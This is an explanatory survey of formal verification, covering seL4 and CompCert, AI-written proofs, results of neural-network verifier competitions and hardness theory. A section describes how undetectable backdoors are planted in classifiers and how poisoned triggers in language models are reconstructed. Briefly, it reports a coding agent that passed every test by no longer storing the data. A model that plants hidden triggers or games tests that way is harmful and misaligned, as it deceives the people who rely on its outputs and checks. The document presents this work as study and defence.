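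Wrong answers are rare among the leading tools, partly because of the penalties. Infer, an older entry of a different kind that no team supported in 2026, did far worse, scoring −104,028 on the Hardness set. All 6,789 programs in that set are correct, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 false alarms. The leading tools may have higher error rates on unfamiliar code, since the tasks are public and teams can fix mistakes in their tools before the final run.

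### Verified systems and their assumptions

For stronger guarantees on larger programs, people write proofs themselves, using a proof assistant that checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. Its proofs are roughly 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines for every line of C. The original verification took about 20 person-years.

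The proofs connect several descriptions of the kernel. The simplest defines what each operation should do and is about 3,000 lines long, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). A more detailed one describes how the operations work, and the most detailed is the C code itself. At each level, the proof shows that the more detailed version can do only what the simpler one allows.

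The developers designed the kernel so that they could prove it correct. They kept it small, let it respond to interrupts only at chosen points, and avoided some features of C that complicate proofs, such as pointers to local variables.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work proved security properties and extended the proofs to other processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in August 2026 that it had proved confidentiality for 64-bit ARM processors, meaning that one application cannot learn another's information without authorisation. It had finished the basic correctness proof for these processors in 2024. The guarantee still depends on a published list of assumptions, and it doesn't cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes.

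CompCert addresses the assumption about the compiler. It translates C into machine code, and its developers proved that the translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny, and Zhang and colleagues say that projects of this kind usually take several person-years. CompCert's theorem depends on formal descriptions of C and the processor, and it does not cover source programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

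### Proofs written by AI

In early 2026, AI models could write some of seL4's proofs, but with a lot of help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small 7-billion-parameter model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues' model learned from other seL4 proofs, and for each theorem it received the exact statement along with relevant definitions and lemmas, which people had spent years developing. Its result therefore does not mean that it could have saved half of the 20 person-years.

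*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, from March 2026, found that language models still struggled to write complete proofs even with this kind of help. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois similarly found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code completed many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager".

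By October 2026, AI models were writing entire proofs for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to check for crashes, into specifications that cover every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally on all inputs below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

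There are more than 10^(150 million) such inputs. A huge number of inputs therefore doesn't prevent verification if the program treats them in a regular way.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian-language news site OpenNET. The proof for one compiled program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

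In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One property, forward secrecy, prevents an attacker who steals today's keys from reading older messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for the proofs on their own, producing about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The result covers one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

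Both projects verified compiled machine code, so their proofs do not have to assume that the compiler is correct, though they do rely on formal models of the processor. The projects are strong evidence that AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed to write proofs, since people needed 20 person-years to verify one small kernel, while Anthropic's project covered 123 libraries. The comparison is inexact because "never crashes" is a much weaker specification than seL4's, which defines what every operation should do, and because the number of lines is a poor measure of the human effort saved.

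Mistakes in AI-written proofs matter little, because the proof assistant rejects them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) made this argument before either project appeared. But the proof assistant doesn't check whether the specification is right. For libsignal, the specifications and the model of the processor total about 26,000 lines, and an error there could make a valid proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the point is sound.

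Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives an example of an incomplete requirement. A coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result still passed every test. The requirement in a proof can also be incomplete. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

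### What trained networks lack

A feedforward network is in some ways simpler than the programs in the competition, because it has no pointers and no loops that might run forever. If its code is correct, termination and memory safety are easy to prove whatever the weights are. Proving that it computes the right outputs is difficult.

In the loop, s = 2i holds because the programmer chose the two lines in its body to work together. Most programs have many properties that hold for similar reasons, even if nobody writes the reasons down. Anthropic's project suggests that these unwritten reasons are often enough to find a proof, since Claude could find proofs for compiled code whose programmers had not planned for verification.

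Ordinary training adjusts weights until the outputs are good enough on examples, without requiring the result to have a short explanation. A network might meet its specification only because thousands of unrelated numbers happen to balance, and a proof might then have to consider an enormous number of activation patterns. Programmers mostly avoid such worst cases because they have to understand their own code.

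Abstract interpretation carries over to neural networks most easily, because it doesn't need the author to supply reasons. Verifiers use it to pass ranges from layer to layer, and they lose precision the same way as in the loop. For Bollig's exact maximum network with inputs between 0 and 10, simple ranges only show that the output is at most 20, although the true output never exceeds 10.

Applying the other methods to a network would require more, starting with a specification of what the network should do. No formula defines which images show a pedestrian, so we can't completely specify a pedestrian detector. But software verification often uses partial specifications too. Proving that a library never crashes doesn't show that its results are correct, just as proving that small changes to an image never alter its label doesn't show that the label is right.

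Verifying a network would also require something like invariants, which are facts about each layer that follow from facts about the previous layer and together imply the specification. Training could produce these facts along with the weights. The method that trains a controller together with an energy-like function does this for one kind of system.

A network would be easier to verify if it consisted of parts with separate specifications. The proof of seL4 uses many lemmas about individual functions, so after a change to one function, people can keep the lemmas that don't depend on it. Retraining usually changes weights throughout a network, which may invalidate the whole proof.

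Another option is to leave the network unverified and check its outputs. AlphaProof Code already does this. Nobody has verified the language models that write its proofs, but their errors cannot make the system accept a false theorem unless the proof checker has a flaw. VerSAILLE's limits for aircraft controllers could be used in the same way. If a program enforces them while the system runs, the safety proof does not have to involve the weights. This design requires a test for acceptable outputs that is simpler than the network, and a safe response when an output fails the test. Rejecting a proof wastes only computing time, but an aircraft needs a safe manoeuvre to fall back on.

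## Measured results of neural network verifiers

In the main yearly competition for neural network verifiers, the best tool in 2026 correctly answered 94% of the problems, although verification is NP-hard in the worst case. The leading tools pass bounds from layer to layer and split a problem into cases if the bounds are too loose to prove the specification.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

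The network

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

has two neurons and clips x to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that x lies between −2 and 2 and that the specification forbids outputs above 1.2. The network meets it, since its highest output is 1, but a verifier has to prove this.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron receives x − 1, which lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 on the network's output, which is too loose. The first neuron outputs 2 only if x is 2, and the second then outputs 1, but intervals don't record this connection.

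Linear bounds keep track of x. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line x/2 + 1, which joins the two ends of its graph. The second neuron's output is never below s(x − 1), for any slope s from 0 to 1. With s = 1/2, the network's output is at most

(x/2 + 1) − (x − 1)/2 = 1.5.

This bound is tighter because the x terms cancel. It is still above 1.2, though, and no other slope does better.

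The verifier now splits the problem by the sign of the first neuron's weighted sum, which here is x itself:

- If x is between −2 and 0, both neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0.
- If x is between 0 and 2, the first neuron outputs exactly x. With s = 1, the network's output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so the network meets the specification.

The difference between intervals and linear bounds grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some linear bounds with intervals to save memory when verifying classifiers of handwritten digits. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in a network with six layers.

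Branch and bound repeats such splits. The verifier computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose. It certifies the network once it proves every case, and rejects it as soon as one case gives a counterexample. Every split can double the number of cases, so the search tree may grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes.

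In the example, the split also halved the range of x. A split on a neuron in a later layer gives a more complicated condition on the inputs, and *Closing the Loop* explains that simple bound propagation can't use it. The β-CROWN method solves this problem. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z is at least 0 in one of the cases. For any β ≥ 0, the output y is then at most y + βz, so every upper bound on y + βz is also an upper bound on y. β-CROWN searches for the β that gives the tightest bound. This requires only matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many thousands of cases at once.

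### Results of the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. All networks and specifications come in standard file formats, and each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark, a set of related instances, should total at most six hours, though two benchmarks exceeded this.

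A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got zero for no answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. The other six benchmarks formed an extended track.

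Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds and branch and bound described above, won both tracks. In the regular track it proved 1,982 specifications (59%) and refuted 1,182 (35%), leaving 209 (6%) without a correct answer. The table shows its results on ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Specification | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice is suitable for a range of aircraft positions and speeds | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
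| safeNLP | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | A logical formula has no solution | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NN4Sys | Predictions in database and video software stay within limits | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Tiny camera movements don't change the label | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
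| TinyImageNet | The same | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | The same | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | The same | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | The same | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these benchmarks show that worst-case hardness doesn't prevent useful proofs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, far too many for a tool to try every activation pattern. In the first study of these networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved many of them in about two seconds.

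The SAT ReLU benchmark translates logical formulas into neural networks, as the proof of NP-hardness does. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives networks of up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools solved all 100 instances. However, the formulas are random, and much harder formulas exist.

The overall percentages depend on which benchmarks the competition includes. Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without that benchmark, the share of instances the winner leaves open rises from 6% to 9%. Most of the open instances concern image classifiers, and several of the image benchmarks are deliberately difficult. For CIFAR-100, for example, the designers removed every image that linear bounds alone could verify. The percentages are therefore not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

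SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries to prove the specification with linear bounds, but never splits the problem as branch and bound does. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples (85% as many as the winner) but only 544 proofs (27% as many as the winner).

### The ranking and the comparison with 2025

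In the regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. It solved 56 fewer instances than alpha-beta-CROWN and had no wrong answers.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The scoring was the same as the following year's, and alpha-beta-CROWN won both times, as it had every year since 2021. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second, PyRAT third and CORA fourth.

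The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and VGGNet16 moved into it from the extended track. Comparing total scores for the two years therefore doesn't show how much the tools improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

Participants also propose many of the benchmarks, which may favour their own tools. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. On one of these, on the stability of a drone controller, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine.

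### Wrong answers and unconfirmed proofs

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track. The count includes false proofs as well as missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Tool | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its wrong answers on safeNLP, which reduced its score there to zero. If those answers had merely earned no points, NeuralSAT would have narrowly beaten PyRAT for third place.

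The winner's one wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Such tests are necessary because nobody usually knows the right answer in advance. If a tool falsely claims a proof, the organisers can detect the error only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark has known answers.

Some of the "proofs" that earned points are therefore less certain than others. For example, SobolBox tests many inputs and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds violates the specification. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu without a penalty, and all of those specifications may well be true, even though it didn't prove them.

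The vision transformer results raise a similar question. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that this version may therefore not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result stands because nobody has refuted it, but the other tools' results confirm at most part of it.

Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Software verifiers already provide such proofs for many tasks, and researchers have begun to develop them for neural networks.

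### Counterexamples near a decision boundary

A counterexample should be easy to check by running the network on it. However, most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounding. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount. This relaxed the specification, so a network could meet the exact version and violate the relaxed one. One tool could then earn points for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same specification.

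The 2026 competition introduced stricter rules. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the computed output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.
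- If it misses by more, the answer is wrong.

If the specification requires outputs below 1, an input with the output 0.99995 falls under the second rule. Two tools can therefore still earn points for contradictory answers, but the competition no longer treats an input that almost violates the specification as evidence against a proof.

No choice of tolerance removes the problem completely. For example, the exact output for an input might be 1.00000001, a slight violation. In 32-bit arithmetic, one order of additions might give 1, which confirms the violation, while another gives 0.99999994, the next number below 1, which doesn't. Fixing the software and its version gives everyone in the competition the same verdict, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't provide a verdict that holds for every implementation.

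### The largest networks

VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 specifications range from changes to one pixel to small changes to the whole image. The winner proved all 18, and three other tools proved at least 15.

The transformers in the dedicated benchmark are nearly 2,000 times smaller. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specification allows each colour value to change by one step out of 255. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN could not resolve 77 of the 200 instances.

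The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, and then applies softmax. Bounds on such products are looser than bounds on ReLU neurons. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. Two benchmarks include networks with more than 60 million parameters but only two to five inputs, and the winner settled all but one of their 53 instances.

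Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small one by current standards, has 8 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as VGGNet16 and 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. No tool in the competition verified a complete language model.

Memory is one obstacle. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB in 32-bit format, and a verifier also has to store the bounds, but the GPUs in the competition had at most 24 GB.

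Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion parameters and found that splitting the work between two GPUs reduced the memory needed on each from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But this network had a single hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. In deeper networks, they had to use looser intervals to apply the same technique. Another technique left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

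### What the specifications cover

Most specifications for image classifiers are local, meaning they concern small changes to one particular image, so proving them for 200 images proves nothing about the next one. The changes can also be tiny, as in MetaRoom, where the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

Some specifications cover a network's whole range of inputs, such as all states of a small control system. These networks usually have few inputs. In one benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, the networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

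SafeNLP is the benchmark closest to language models. It concerns questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To create a specification, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers. It gives no guarantee for a new rewording that falls outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

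Developers had also trained many of the networks in ways that made them easier to verify. The competition includes data on six image classifiers trained to make their robustness provable. Their designer ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Unlike the competition's percentages, these results come from images not selected for difficulty.

One of the networks labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of all images, the label was correct and the verifier proved that changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value wouldn't alter it. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6%. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 were about 58% accurate, and the verifier found proofs for about 35% of images. Training for provable robustness thus makes proofs possible for many ordinary images, but the networks still make many mistakes, and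 those with stronger guarantees are less accurate.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A separate competition tests tools on neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, whose controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Every specification has a time limit, so the undecidability proofs for unlimited running time don't apply.

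In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and the specification requires a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 steps. All four tools proved that the controller meets the specification, each in less than four seconds.

Longer or more complicated tasks are harder to verify because approximation errors accumulate. The quadrotor benchmark also lasts 50 steps, but its drone has 12 state variables. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

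No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulations suggested that the controller was safe, but within the 40 steps CORA's set of possible states grew too large to prove this. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities. The tools had also failed on the full problem in 2025. The other results barely changed from that year, except that JuliaReach became much faster.

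A tool's verdict can depend on how it models the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range if it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and found a violation under that model.

Training can also make a large difference to verification time. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers with the same architecture (two hidden layers of 64 neurons each). One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The developers trained the other to be robust, using whole sets of possible states at a time so that small uncertainties would have less effect on its commands. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22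 seconds respectively, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

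## Evidence about trained networks, as opposed to worst cases

The networks in the hardness proofs have weights chosen to encode a logical formula or a Turing machine. Trained networks get their weights differently, so they may be much easier to verify. The competition results suggest that many small ones are, but they provide little evidence about large networks or about why a proof succeeds. Some theorists have proved that verification stays hard for less contrived networks, and others have looked for structure in trained networks that makes proofs shorter.

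### Random noise in the weights

A hard instance might depend on an exact coincidence among its weights. The chains that Bausch and colleagues built for the spectral gap problem are delicate in this way. If hard networks were just as delicate, the randomness in training would almost never produce one.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies this possibility with smoothed analysis, a method that explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases. An adversary picks a network, every weight and bias receives a small random change, and a verifier's running time is averaged over these changes. The question is whether some verifier's average running time is polynomial for every network the adversary could pick.

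Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier is fast when small random noise is added to weights chosen by an adversary, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that rarely errs, which few complexity theorists expect. The adversary's weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Rounding a weight just below 1 to bfloat16 can change it by four times that amount. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each neuron.

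The proof translates logical formulas into networks, with four neurons for each clause. Three of them together add 1/3 for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true literal after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a formula with m clauses, the network's highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

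In Wurm's translation, the highest outputs for a formula with a solution and one without may differ by only 1, however long the formulas are. Noise in thousands of weights could add up to more than that. Soltanalian instead relies on Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold at once from formulas in which at most 90% can. The network's highest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

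The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it stays below this margin with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, that is more than 99.96%. A fast verifier for the noisy network would therefore nearly always give the right answer about the original formula.

This removes one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, because the adversary still picks the network before noise is added, and training doesn't start from a difficult formula. Soltanalian notes that fast algorithms may still exist for networks with few inputs or for trained networks with large margins.

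### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Results from cryptography come closer to typical networks, because they concern networks with randomly drawn weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

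One of their constructions works for every classifier. It adds a component that changes the output if part of the input is a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without that key, even someone who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This guarantee assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who studies the weights might notice the added component.

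The other construction withstands a detector that has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method with one hidden layer of cosine neurons. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, so that adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the sign of every neuron's output and therefore the classification.

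Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie modern cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but it relies on a different assumption.

The dishonest company only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it could still prove to the bank that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. The backdoor fails if the bank supplies the random numbers or if the two generate them together. The bank could also average the classifier's output over many noisy copies of each input, which removes the effect of small changes without detecting anything. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's changes can be.

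These results also imply that any efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks, even if they are robust. If it could certify a substantial share of them, it could also be used to detect backdoors, because it would never certify a backdoored network. The theorem rules out such an efficient detector.

But this conclusion is weak for the lattice-based construction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial perturbations against its networks without the key. Even the honest networks aren't robust, so a verifier is right not to certify them.

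Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem with a different kind of backdoor, which also works in deep networks. Adding their key to an input changes the input a lot but the output very little. In one demonstration, a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot gave an output much closer to the original's than another picture of an ankle boot did. The construction has three requirements:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers.
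- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

If n is much larger than m, the honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. Honest networks of this kind must therefore also map some pairs of different inputs to nearly identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair without the key.

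This is the strongest evidence here that verification can be hard for typical networks, and it doesn't depend on a malicious trainer. The hard part is finding the counterexample, since its existence is almost certain in advance. The evidence covers only networks whose first layer stays random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training.

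An attacker who can only mislabel training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a training procedure that installs a trigger from labelled examples is also a method for learning that trigger. A defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to reconstruct the trigger, and an attacker can't use this method to install a trigger that is too hard to learn.

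Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded. When learning the trigger required solving a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and in practice these may be hard to get. Kaneko's theorem also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether a model has one. (Wurm's worst-case result about trigger detection is independent of all these constructions.)

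### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such knowledge to shorten proofs of how well a network performs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no feedforward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

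All the networks learned roughly the same method. When a number in the input rises by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. For the input 10, 11, 12, 13, about 71% of the attention goes to 13. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention, so 13 gets the highest score.

There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues compared this with 101 shorter proof strategies. The table gives four examples, with averages over the 151 networks:

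| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without adjusting for averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention computes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it also gives the right answer for mixtures of these inputs. This strategy reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

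Bounding parts of the network separately saves more computation, but the bounds may then rely on different worst cases for the same number, which weakens the overall bound. Moving the average effect of one part into another before bounding them reduces this loss. It doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

These proofs cover all inputs, unlike most image specifications in the competition, but they concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify which inputs cause them, so it wouldn't be enough for a specification that forbids even one dangerous output.

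The main obstacle is noise, meaning small parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices by simpler ones, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination of errors. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound was worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem in deeper networks.

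Later researchers found tighter bounds for networks that learn operations from group theory, but they still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate these proofs with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of a few features. In principle, one general procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

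In practice, bounds for individual layers can already be informative, but the errors are too large to give a useful bound for a whole model, even a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. After the crosscoder was trained to avoid this, keeping only the most important feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, up from 10%.

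### The no-coincidence conjecture

Short proofs of this kind require networks that have short explanations. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a reason to think that trained networks have them. ARC, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

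A trained network is unlikely in a similar sense, because it makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights. ARC hopes to use explanations of this fact to estimate how often a network will fail in rare cases, and to notice when the network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. The explanations don't have to be understandable to people.

The conjecture itself concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's output determines its input. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives C and a string of advice, such that:

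- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept

Suppose n is 10, so 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, about 1,024 of these would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none would is about e^−1024, which is below 10^−444. A circuit with property P should therefore have some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. The advice would describe this kind of structure.

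ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but this made the conjecture too easy because V could test a few random inputs. Violations of property P can be too rare for such tests to find.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. If V also had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to the doubtful claim that NP = coNP. An online post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under an additional assumption any percentage below 100 can replace the 99%.

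The conjecture thus requires much less than verification does. V may accept some circuits that lack the property, and ARC gives an example where it probably must. A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits that have the property, and there may be no short advice that separates them from the other 63%. A verifier that certified both would be unsound, so V's acceptance would be evidence that a circuit has the property, but not a proof.

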